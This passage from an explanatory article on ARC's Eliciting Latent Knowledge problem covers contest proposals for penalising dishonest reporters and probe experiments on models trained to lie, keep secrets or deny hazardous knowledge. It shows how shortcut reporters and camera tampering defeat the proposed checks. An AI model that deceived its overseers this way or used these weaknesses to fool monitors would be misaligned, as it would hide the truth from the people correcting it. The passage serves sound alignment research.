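Suppose, for example, that the honest reporter always needs 100 units of computation, and a human simulator that waits for the complete video needs 150. The dishonest reporter uses one unit in every case to look for a shortcut. In a tenth of the training cases, the diamond is safe and the dishonest reporter can predict after 40 units that the person will believe it is safe. In the rest, it finds no shortcut and does the same work as the honest reporter.

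| Reporter | Shortcut available (10% of cases) | No shortcut (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With the shortcut | 41 | 101 | 95 |
| Human simulator | 150 | 150 | 150 |

All three reporters answer every training question correctly, so the penalty determines which one is selected. It rules out the plain human simulator, but it favours the reporter with the shortcut over the honest one. The shortcut saves 60 units when it works, and looking for it uses one unit, so it gives a net saving on average if it works in more than one case in 60. If the predictor needed a thousand times as much computation and the search still used one unit, the shortcut would only have to work in more than one case in 60,000.

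Now suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The robber is competent and leaves no clue. After 40 units of computation, the reporter can predict that the person will never believe the diamond is gone, so it stops and answers that the diamond is safe, without having determined whether the theft will happen. The honest reporter continues to 100 units, finds that the robber takes the diamond, and reports this. The vault's AI could rig the camera in the same way, and if the search procedure relies on the reporter that stops early, it will favour plans that rig the camera.

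The Alignment Research Center generalised this into a condition of its contest, requiring proposals to handle cases where a model can predict what a person will believe before it has computed what is true. The person has AI assistance, so using a better-informed person to label the data does not remove the problem. The contest rules also included the possibility of tampering that disconnects the camera and the vault's devices from the real world and connects them to a convincing simulation. After that, nothing that happens in the vault can affect what the person believes.

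If the theft can never affect the footage, a predictor trained only to forecast footage has no obvious reason to compute whether the theft happens, and ELK does not require a reporter to reveal what the predictor never computed. ARC's simplified predictor avoids this problem because it infers every variable in its Bayes net, including those that make no difference to the video. For other predictors, the counterexample needs a theft that affects the forecast in a way a person would not notice.

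### Whether training needs any tampering

The penalty gives gradient descent a reason to find the shortcut only if the shortcut is useful during training. Keeping tampering out of the training data may not prevent this, because a shortcut can also be useful in ordinary cases.

Suppose that if the diamond is in the room at one moment, then at the next moment either it is still there or something so confusing has happened that people can't tell. People leave the confusing cases out of the training data because they can't label them. In the remaining cases, if the diamond is there at the first moment, it is always there at the second. A reporter can therefore work out whether the diamond is there at the first moment, without working out whether it is there at the second, and still answer every training question correctly. In the confusing cases, it will say that the diamond is there even when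 it has gone.

This works even better with a looser stopping rule that Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote. The reporter answers that the diamond is in the room as soon as it can show that the person is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is missing. Someone without that confidence either thinks the diamond is there, so the answer is correct on the training distribution, or is unsure, and then nobody uses the question for training.

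A reporter can also save time by relying on regularities that have nothing to do with belief. If every robber in the training data who reached the pedestal took the diamond, the reporter could stop when a robber got there and answer that the diamond was gone. It would then raise a false alarm if a robber reached the pedestal but turned back. Penalties on computation generally have this weakness, since they reward any assumption that saves time in training, whether or not it holds elsewhere.

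### Letting the reporter choose what to read

The downstream penalty adds up the computation needed for each variable a reporter uses. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave prizes to Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis for ideas that restrict the reporter's access to the predictor in other ways. One idea was to penalise the number of variables the reporter reads, however much computation they take. Another was to redesign the reporter so that it has to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor's state.

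If the reporter can choose which variables to read as it goes along, penalising the number it reads runs into almost the same counterexample. Determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than determining the truth. In the robber's case, a few variables that describe the rigged camera might determine what the person will believe, while the reporter might have to read hundreds more about the robber to find out what happens to the diamond. A reporter that minimises the average number of variables it reads will read only the ones about the camera.

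A more elaborate version adds a second model, the reconstructor, which sees the same variables as the reporter and tries to predict parts of the video from them. The reporter receives a penalty if the reconstructor succeeds. This targets the human simulator quite precisely, because a simulator needs information about what the video shows. However, a simulator may need very little of that information to predict a person's belief. For example, one variable might record that nothing in the footage will alarm anybody. That variable reveals almost nothing about what the camera shows at any given moment, so the reconstructor fails and the penalty is low. An honest reporter might need the positions of everyone in the vault to establish that the diamond is safe, and the reconstructor could work out much of the video from those positions, so the honest reporter would receive a higher penalty than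 the simulator.

These counterexamples had the same structure as the one in ARC's report but were not technically identical to it, so it was unclear to the judges whether they counted as new. The judges seldom had to decide, because most of the proposals also contained other components that took more work to defeat.

The same difficulty came up with proposals to reward a reporter if its answers help a person predict the rest of the video. The human simulator is very good at this because it looks at the whole predicted video, then reports what someone would believe after watching it. A person who accepts those beliefs will tend to predict well, since they describe a world that works as people expect. The simulator has to compute the rest of the video before it answers, so one could try to penalise that extra work. But this penalty again has trouble with cases where a model can identify successful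 tampering before it knows the truth.

### Fixing in advance what the reporter can read

The shortcut depends on the reporter adapting to each case, reading a few variables when they are enough to predict the person's belief and more when they are not. One could prevent this by choosing a small set of variables for each question in advance and allowing the reporter to read only those. Such a reporter is called local. Simulating a person in every case could require a great many variables, because the reporter would need enough to reconstruct whatever the person might notice in the video, while translating honestly might require only the variables for one place at one time.

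This could work well in the Game of Life. Whether a given pattern is at a given place at step 30 depends only on the cells there at that step. If the predictor stores each cell in the same position every time, the answer always depends on the same few variables and never on the later history.

The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor need not be organised like this. It might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, adding each claim as it infers it. The claim that the diamond has left the room might be twelfth on the list in one case and four-thousandth in another, depending on what else the predictor inferred first or on details unrelated to the diamond. A reporter that always reads the same positions in the list would usually find unrelated claims. A reporter that could search the list would find the right entry, but it would again be choosing what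 to read and could use the shortcut.

The argument shows that locality cannot be a general requirement, since it would sometimes exclude honest reporters along with dishonest ones. It does not show that today's networks store facts so unpredictably. If researchers found that a particular predictor kept the relevant facts in fixed places, a local reporter might suit it well. Locality also matters for methods that edit the predictor's state, because the right edit is much easier to make if each answer depends on a known set of variables.

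### Showing the reporter a random part

Other contestants proposed giving each of many reporters a random selection of the predictor's variables. Some selections might include everything an honest reporter needs but leave out something a human simulator needs. Reporters trained on those selections could succeed only by being honest.

This fails if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, which ARC considers possible because the human's model stays the same size while the predictor grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the translator needs 10,000 particular variables and the simulator needs ten others. If each variable is selected independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 99.93% for even one selection in 1,000 to include everything the translator needs. About 99.3% of selections then include all ten of the simulator's variables, so only about one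 selection in 145,000 allows translation but not simulation.

With enough reporters, a few might get such a selection. But more than 99% would be able to simulate a person, and someone would have to work out which of the rest to trust. If the simulator could get the same information from several places, useful selections would be even rarer, though choosing variables in related groups or in some cleverer pattern could make them more common. ARC thought that approaches of this kind might be quantitatively stronger than the others, but that the same counterexamples would apply.

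Another group of entries hid random parts of the reporter's input, which might include the clue that would tell a person what was going on. A human simulator would then have to guess whether the clue was there. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that gives the best answer it can under this uncertainty and allows for people labelling only the cases they feel confident about. Guessing at missing footage may be harder than watching complete footage, but a predictor that works from incomplete inputs has the same difficulty. If simulation needed much less computation than translation to begin with, it can still need less.

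### Compressing the predictor's state

Instead of selecting variables, one can train another model to summarise the predictor's state and give the reporter only the summary. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal of this kind, as did an entrant called "P". The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to work out in detail what a person will believe. To achieve this, training can minimise the summary's length or penalise summaries from which another model can reconstruct the video.

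The compressor can defeat both versions by simulating a person. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, which have about a million possible combinations of answers. The compressor works out how probable each combination would seem to a person who had watched the predicted video. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities and encodes it, using few bits for likely combinations and many for unlikely ones. In an ideal code, a combination with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

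The reporter then only has to decode the answers from a very short summary, which reveals nothing about the video beyond what follows from those answers and repeats all of the person's mistakes. According to the Alignment Research Center, this summary is substantially better than one that leaves the translating to the reporter, because it can leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. An honest compressor could also translate the state itself and write down the true answers just as briefly. But getting training to produce that compressor, rather than a dishonest one that gives the same answers on the training distribution, would be the original problem again.

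ARC was less sure of this counterexample than of the others. The most obvious way to build the dishonest compressor is to go through every world the person might consider. Even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, so a real compressor would need a good approximation. Such approximations exist in some settings, but assuming one is always available is a further pessimistic assumption about the world. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate some parts of the state honestly and imitate a person for others.

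### Separating the translator from its shortcuts

The dishonest reporter that the downstream penalty selects is a similar mixture. In nine-tenths of the invented training cases it finds no shortcut and has to work out what really happened, so it must contain a working translator. Christiano and colleagues see this as a promising starting point, because they think the hardest part of the problem may be finding any task that is best done by translating honestly. If honest translation is the best way to handle most cases of a penalised task, the remaining step is to extract the translator from the reporter.

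This would be fairly easy if people knew the shortcut in advance. They could combine it with an unknown second component and search for the component that gives the combination the lowest loss. Using the table's figures, a translator plus the shortcut averages 95 units. A human simulator plus the same shortcut averages 140, because it must wait for the complete video whenever the shortcut fails. The search therefore selects the translator, and people can then discard the shortcut. The translator averages 100 units by itself, but by then nobody is selecting reporters for speed. When the robber rigs the camera, the translator keeps computing until it reaches the theft.

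In general, though, people won't know which shortcuts work, because that depends on the predictor, how people reason and the training data. If there were a second shortcut that nobody had thought of, the search could build it into the component that people meant to keep.

ARC's suggestion is to find the shortcuts by imitative generalisation, the search for information that helps a person do a task. When the task is to forecast videos, the method has three parts. It considers possible changes to the person's beliefs about the world. A network learns to imitate the forecasts that the person, with AI assistance, would make after adopting a given change. The method then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty on changes that the person finds improbable. One natural way to write the score of a change *B* is

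score(*B*) = log P(*B*) + Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *B*),

where P stands for the person's own probabilities, *x*ᵢ is what the person sees in case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is what happens next. In the vault, *B* might include the fact that repeatedly accessing one location in memory can corrupt the camera. A person might find this surprising at first, but it would improve their forecasts in enough cases to make up for that.

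*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which grew out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, describes the method's aim as getting answers closer to those a person would give after learning from all the model's data. The person's judgement then determines how lessons from the data apply to new cases, which ordinary training leaves to the network.

ARC first considered the method as a way to produce better labels, and found that it could fail if the best model of the world did not use the concepts people care about. The search might discard the variables for "diamond" and "robber", or keep them but change what they mean, which could be worse if nobody noticed. The most useful information might be an instruction to run a certain physics simulation. A person who followed it could predict the video accurately without being able to tell whether there was a diamond in the room.

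With the downstream penalty, the task is to answer questions using little computation. The search might give the person a way to translate the predictor's variables, and tricks such as stopping once the viewer's belief is predictable. Someone who understands why that trick works can see that it will fail when a robber has rigged the camera, and can leave it out once speed no longer matters.

The plan therefore depends on whether the person can tell the translation from the tricks. They should be able to if the information is a set of rules with recognisable purposes. It is much less clear that they could if the search returns millions of numbers that improve their score for reasons nobody can follow, because the translation and the tricks could be as thoroughly mixed as they were in the original reporter. Penalising improbable information favours rules that make sense to people, but in ARC's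 worst cases the honest translation is itself long and complicated.

*Imitative Generalisation* says that so many serious questions remain open that the method is more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *notes on learning the prior* presents it as instructive to work through, but not as a complete plan for alignment. ARC was unsure whether anyone could get it to work in practice. The noise-variable penalty does not depend on imitative generalisation, and was among the penalties that ARC thought worth trying in an emergency.

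## Do earlier layers give more truthful answers? Experiments on language models

The downstream penalty favours a reporter that can answer before the predictor has finished its forecast. This helps only if the truth can be read at that earlier stage, which researchers can test on language models. A language model passes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model uses the stream after the last layer to choose its next word. Researchers can train a separate probe on each layer and see which probes are still correct when the model's output is wrong.

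### Models that err only for "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Like the models EleutherAI used to test its successor to CCS, these answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and make errors when it contains "Bob". Bob's errors follow a particular rule in each dataset. For example, he accepts a sum if it equals the true total with the first digit increased by one, and he treats a region's largest city as its capital.

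The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output is correct. Their labels therefore match both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to output, which differ on Bob's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true item above a false one. A probe below 0.5, the level of guessing, tends to rank items the wrong way round. They then calculated

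share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. For hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

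| Probe | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

These results depend on the layer. Early layers gave little signal of any kind. Probes on middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, while probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes copied the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on the kind of prompts used in training. This rule is a crude downstream penalty, because it picks the earliest of several probes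 that do about equally well in training. They proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better, so the table is not an independent test of the rule.

The truth was still present at the last layer. A probe trained there with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. But probes trained only on Alice's examples picked up different features at different depths.

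The reverse experiment is less encouraging for ELK. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not switch to the correct answers that the model gave when Alice's name appeared. This suggests that the model represents Bob's answer even when the prompt names Alice. If a mistaken belief can be read from layers as early as the truth can, preferring early layers won't distinguish the two. The labels could distinguish them in this experiment, because Alice's correct answers contradict Bob's rule on many of the training questions, but in ELK a person's beliefs agree with every label.

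Mallen and colleagues recognise a related gap. Their model relies on the truth for questions people can check and on something else when Bob appears. But another model might always rely on something other than the truth, which would lead it to give wrong answers only on questions nobody can check.

The researchers mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that makes small, constrained changes to a model's weights. When they changed all the weights instead, the average share recovered fell only from 56% to 53%. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning had only added a late switch to a model that otherwise computed the truth as before. Varying the wording of the prompts lowered the share more. In the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, the average fell from 63% to 41%, and CCS fell from 67% to roughly zero.

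The one advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely copied the model's output, even in later layers. If they worked on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked on Bob's hard ones too. But training them without labels on all the prompts cut the share recovered to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiments on Mamba, a recurrent network. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has direct access to all the earlier text, while a recurrent network carries forward a summary of fixed size. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with a transformer of similar size. In both, probes trained on Alice's easy questions had an AUROC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones. They also trained a simple translation that turns each layer's activations into a guess at the next word. In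 Mamba, as in transformers, these guesses improved steadily from earlier to later layers.

### Networks that predict tampered measurements

A quirky model gives wrong answers, whereas ARC's predictor correctly forecasts misleading observations. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used a setup closer to ARC's vault example, training networks to predict measurements that someone may have falsified. In one of their four datasets, each input is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The program then checks the list for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". The robber may remove the diamond after the protector has rigged all three checks.

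Each dataset has a trusted set, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set, where some don't. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. The score is the AUROC for this task.

One method trains a network to predict the measurements on both sets, then freezes the network and trains a new probe on the trusted set. The probe learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, which in trusted cases is equivalent to the outcome being good. Its input is the activations the network uses to predict the measurements, so it is a reporter attached at the most downstream point. On a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, this probe tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

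Another method uses disagreement between measurements. If the list passes the check for shine but fails the one for hardness, someone may have tampered with it clumsily. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where all the measurements looked good.

| Dataset | What the method must determine | Network's AUROC for individual measurements | How the disagreement probe did |
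|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | 0.97 | Accurate, beating simple methods |
| Generated stories | Will the company really make its profit? | 0.92 | Best method, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | 0.84 | Better than simple methods, far below a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct, or does it only pass its tests? | 0.77 | Worse than simple methods |

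Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond dataset. It is unclear how close they came to the performance of a probe trained on the truth, because the paper's summary describes them as coming close but its main results section says that none did.

The last two datasets contain no strong evidence left behind by failed tampering, which may be why the disagreement probe did worse on them. This matters for ARC's worst case, where undetectable tampering need not resemble any detectable kind. The benchmark also did not test tampering that an AI had optimised to avoid detection. The probes read the top of the network, so the results do not show whether an earlier layer would have been better.

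### The truth in the middle and the lie at the end

A later paper, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), isolates the effect of depth more cleanly. In its game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test, then fitted probes using only the prompts with allies.

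For an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same, so the labels can't show which of them a probe reads. For a rival they are opposites. Any given probe therefore satisfies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

when tested on rivals. At the last layer, the AUROC for the truth was 0.006, averaged over three training runs, so the probe read the lie almost perfectly. Probes fitted in the same way reached 1.000 at earlier layers. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly from layer 4 to the end, although it needed labelled lies and had about twice as many training examples.

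This is good evidence for the premise of the downstream penalty when the prompt states the fact outright, but the evidence is weaker when the model has to work the fact out. In another version, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the bit depends on both. Even a probe fitted on allies and rivals was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 only in deeper layers.

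In a repeat run, probes fitted only on allies never exceeded 0.551 at any layer tested and had fallen to 0.374 by layer 40, so truthful examples alone were not enough to find the truth at any of these depths. The result is hard to interpret because the model in this run lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. The layers Jayabahu tested were also up to eight apart, so a useful layer may lie between them. But a model could compute what to say at about the same depth as it computes what is true, in which case reading from earlier layers would not help.

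Accuracy on truthful examples is little help in finding a good probe. On one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two last-layer probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Both probes were perfect on held-out questions from allies. On the same questions from rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

### When the earlier layer is the wrong one

Larger models don't always follow the pattern. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases where Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. They trained probes on statements the model produced when instructed to be honest or deceptive. A probe at layer 20 of 80 had an AUROC of 0.109, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. At layer 40, the AUROC was 0.936.

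The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the lies are denials and most of the honest replies are not. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Among replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe at layer 40 scored 0.779, while randomly chosen directions scored up to 0.733.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that tracks whether the model knows the answer. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and followed each with the same scripted denial. On these identical replies, the direction scored 0.793 at layer 40 and beat random directions at 15 of the 16 depths tested, and in a Mistral model it beat them at all 16. At the middle layer, it only narrowly beat them in Qwen and did not beat them in Gemma, where the test included just 34 lies. The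 lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even this comparison can't fully separate knowledge from topic.

The researchers derived another direction from the difference between role-played liars and honest characters. In Qwen, it stayed near chance until 71% of the way through the network, then reached an AUROC of 0.852 at a layer they chose after seeing the results. The best depth therefore varies between models and between kinds of lie.

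Depth sometimes appears to make no difference. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes on four Gemma 3 models reached AUROCs above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers and above 0.996 everywhere beyond 30%, including the last layer. But the early probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself, so Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer.

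In an appendix, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar problem with selecting layers for ten probes on Llama-3.3-70B. For two of the probes, the general selection procedure picked unusually early layers, where the probes did little or no better than chance on most of the tests. The researchers used layers 22 and 36 for those probes instead. All ten final choices were between layers 18 and 36, before the middle of the network.

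These cases count against preferring early layers without further checks. A probe on a shallow layer can answer the training questions by detecting an instruction to lie, while having no information about whether a reply is true. Like the reporter that defeats the downstream penalty, it relies on a signal that is available before the truth and agrees with the truth in training. One way to avoid relying on a single layer is to average probe scores across several, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) does with six.

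### Reporters that answer in words

A probe answers only the question it was built for, while ARC's reporter is supposed to answer many questions in human language. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* are closer to this. Each reads activations from a copy of the model it started as, or from a version with further fine-tuning. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder words and a question. At each placeholder, the method adds one of the activations to the oracle's own:

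*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at an early layer, *v* is the activation from the other model, and the bars mean a vector's length. The rescaling gives every added activation the same length as *h*.

Training used about a million examples, made up of questions about the other model's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words before or after the activations. The researchers took activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network.

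The next experiments tested the oracles on models with secrets. On the models that played Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best such method.

On ordinary classification questions, the oracles did about equally well with activations from 25% to 75% depth. They did much worse with activations from the first tenth of the network, perhaps partly because they had never trained on layers that early. For secrets, activations from the middle layer worked better than those from 75% depth, which fits the quirky-model results.

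In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained an oracle on each of several layers and found that performance was best 62% of the way through the model. Giving the oracle five neighbouring layers improved it further. These improvements were small, at 0.025 and 0.05 on a benchmark where the original method scored 0.244, and better training questions added more.

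Bauer and colleagues designed their questions to address a weakness called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text that the target model was reading and answers as any reader of that text would. Such an oracle is similar to a human simulator, with text in place of the predicted video. To write the questions, they showed a language model a stretch of the target model's written reasoning and had it ask about a later part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone.

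*Activation Oracles* tests for the same weakness with invented people whose biographies the target model learned in fine-tuning. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles for open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about that person, compared with about 5% without oracle training. This shows that they can read some information that isn't in the prompt, but not very reliably.

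Oracles also make things up. Bauer and colleagues reduced this by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of items. The filter helps because random guesses tend to differ, but it would not remove an error that the oracle makes every time, such as reporting what a person would believe.

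### Choosing a layer and training against depth

In these experiments, researchers chose the layers themselves or compared reporters they had already trained. They did not add a depth penalty to any reporter's training loss. ARC's counterexample, a reporter that stops once a person's belief is predictable, depends on such a penalty.

A linear probe has almost no ability to use this shortcut. It applies the same weights to the same layer every time, so it can't read from an early layer in one case and a later layer in another. An Activation Oracle is more flexible, but it can use a lot of computation even when it reads from an early layer, because it has many layers of its own. It may be able to complete much of the other model's computation, including the part that determines that model's output. ARC's version of the penalty would count this computation too.

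A closer test would need a model that can compute someone's mistaken belief in fewer layers than the truth, and a reporter whose training rewards it for using as little computation as possible, including its own. Jayabahu's queue problem partly fits, since the truth takes many layers to compute while the prompt states outright who is asking.

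## Checking answers after editing the predictor's state

Preferring early layers is an indirect way to make a reporter depend on events in the vault instead of on the footage. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) proposes testing this dependence more directly by changing what the predictor represents about those events and checking whether the reporter's answers change as they should. It was the only proposal of its kind to win a prize in the contest.

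Other contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center replied that a dishonest reporter can vary its answers by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible given the video. The answers therefore have to change in the right way, and in Demski's proposal a person checks whether they do.

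### How the test works

ARC sets out the procedure as follows, mainly with a predictor in mind that does inference in a Bayes net:

1. Take a case and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question *Q* and an answer *A* that differs from the reporter's. The person can suggest these, or a program can pick them at random.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer *A* to *Q*.
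4. Recompute every variable downstream of the change.
5. Ask the reporter a range of other questions about the new state.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

If *R*(*z*, *Q*) is the reporter's answer to *Q* in state *z*, then

*z*′ = the state closest to *z* in which *R*(*z*′, *Q*) = *A*

*z*″ = *z*′ with everything downstream recomputed

penalty = implausibility of *R*(*z*″, *Q*₁), *R*(*z*″, *Q*₂), …, given that the answer to *Q* is *A*.

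Suppose a guard stops a robber at the door, and the person asks what would have happened if the guard had been asleep. For a direct translator, the smallest change is to the variables that represent the guard as awake. Once the rest is recomputed, the robber gets through the door to the pedestal, so the reporter should now answer that the diamond is gone. Its answers about anything the guard doesn't affect, such as whether it was raining when the robber arrived, should stay the same. The smallest-change rule is meant to keep those other facts fixed. Without it, the search could satisfy the request by choosing a state that describes a completely different night.

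The person checking the answers has to remember that the edit is an intervention, which changes only the guard and what follows from the guard being asleep. The honest answer to "Did anybody drug the coffee?" is therefore still no, even though someone who found a guard asleep might suspect that an accomplice had drugged the coffee. A person who expects the answers to explain why the guard is asleep would penalise honest ones.

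In Demski's own version, the reporter both answers the questions and edits the predictor. It must answer each question separately, without information about the other questions or the edit the person requested. People judge its answers in both edited and unedited cases. This version gives training more room to adapt the edits and the answers to each other, which matters in the counterexamples.

### Why answers should follow an edit

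The proposal grew out of the philosophical question of what makes a belief correspond to reality. Nobody can compare a belief with reality directly. In Demski's picture, Alice can judge Bob's beliefs only by comparing them with her own, so she needs to know which parts of his model correspond to which parts of hers. One answer is counterfactual correspondence, where two models correspond if a change in one, together with its consequences, has a counterpart in the other.

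For a translation *T* from the predictor's state to the human's variables, this condition can be written as

*T*(*z* after an edit) = *T*(*z*) after the matching edit.

Editing and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then editing. Demski's example is a computer model of a hurricane. If someone changes the air pressure at one point in the program, the effects should spread through its variables much as they would through the storm. The human simulator violates the condition because an edit that moves the diamond without altering the video or the actions doesn't change its answers.

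Instead of training a reporter, one could search the predictor for computations that respond to edits as people think diamonds and robbers would, but this fails when the predictor reasons backwards from effects to causes. Suppose the first part of the video shows wet footprints, from which the predictor infers that somebody came in. Deleting that conclusion from the predictor's state leaves the footprints in place, because they come earlier in the computation. In the vault, the entry caused the footprints, so without it there would have been none. Demski makes the point with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that estimates probabilities by repeatedly revising a random guess. Its steps do not follow the causal order of the world, even when the model it works on does.

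The relevant consequences of an edit are the ones the predictor predicts, and identifying them requires a translation of the predictor's state, which nobody has. Demski gets around this by having the reporter supply both the translation and the edits, and checking that they agree.

The person's own ideas about cause and effect may be wrong. Demski suggests representing their uncertainty as several causal models and averaging the penalty over them:

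penalty = Σₖ P(causal model *k*) × mismatch with model *k*.

Suppose a person thinks that cutting the power has an 80% chance of disabling the vault's lock and a 20% chance of leaving it working. If each mismatch counts as one, the penalty is 0.2 for a reporter whose answers fit the first outcome, 0.8 for one whose answers fit the second, and 1 for one whose answers fit neither. But if the predictor has correctly inferred that the lock has a battery, the honest reporter gets the 0.8 penalty. Like ARC's consistency checks, the test therefore penalizes honesty when people are systematically mistaken. It needs many edits whose consequences people mostly understand.

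Demski was also unsure about using counterfactuals to define knowledge. Suppose the predictor has seen somebody push the first domino in a row and has established that nothing will interfere. It seems to know that the last domino will fall. Yet if something kept the last domino upright, the predictor would have the same information and still forecast a fall, so its belief would fail a strict counterfactual test. For ELK he preferred to ask how well the reporter's answers correlate with the truth. The editing procedure avoids the domino problem because it changes the predictor's representation of the domino and not just the domino.

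### A missing diamond and an unchanged video

The most informative edit starts from a case where the diamond is clearly safe. The person asks for a state in which a thief has taken the diamond but the forecast video is exactly the same. If the edit succeeds, the reporter is then given the new state like any other.

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator | What the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
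| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the video show it there? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would somebody who opened the vault find it? | No | Yes | No |

An ordinary viewer of this video would believe the diamond was safe, so the simulator reports that it is. The person who requested the edit knows the diamond is gone, so they can penalise a wrong answer in a case that nobody could label from the footage.

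Christiano and colleagues had looked for the same advantage in labels from a trusted operator, but the operator was still limited to tricks a person could understand. With an edit, the person only has to specify the outcome, without knowing how the thief got in or what keeps the picture on the screen, so human understanding no longer limits which cases they can label.

The test also works against the simulator when its own answers determine the edit. Those answers depend only on the video and the actions, so getting it to answer that the diamond is gone requires a change to one of the two that a viewer would notice. If the person has asked for the video to stay the same, they can see either that it changed or that the new actions reveal the theft. A simulator with a deeper understanding of the predictor might make the correct hidden edit, but it would then give the wrong answers in the table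 because it would still be simulating an ordinary viewer.

One variation is to change only the predictor's inputs and let it compute the rest as usual. This avoids states that the predictor would never produce. But someone then has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a hidden theft, which may be a much larger change than editing the state directly. Direct edits can also reach situations that no input would produce.

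The check works only if the edit did what the person asked. They cannot confirm this by looking at the state, because they cannot read it, which is why they need a reporter. Both counterexamples rely on this inability to verify the edit.

### Whether there is anything to edit

An edit is much easier to make correctly if the reporter is local, but the Alignment Research Center does not think this is possible in general. In a predictor that lists its facts in an unpredictable order, dozens of scattered entries, such as the reading of a weight sensor or the reflection on a wall, may depend on the diamond's location. Changing only one entry could make the state contradictory. A search for the smallest change that alters a complicated reporter's answer might find a meaningless combination of small changes. The person would then be judging answers about a state that describes no possible world,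 and an honest reporter might do badly.

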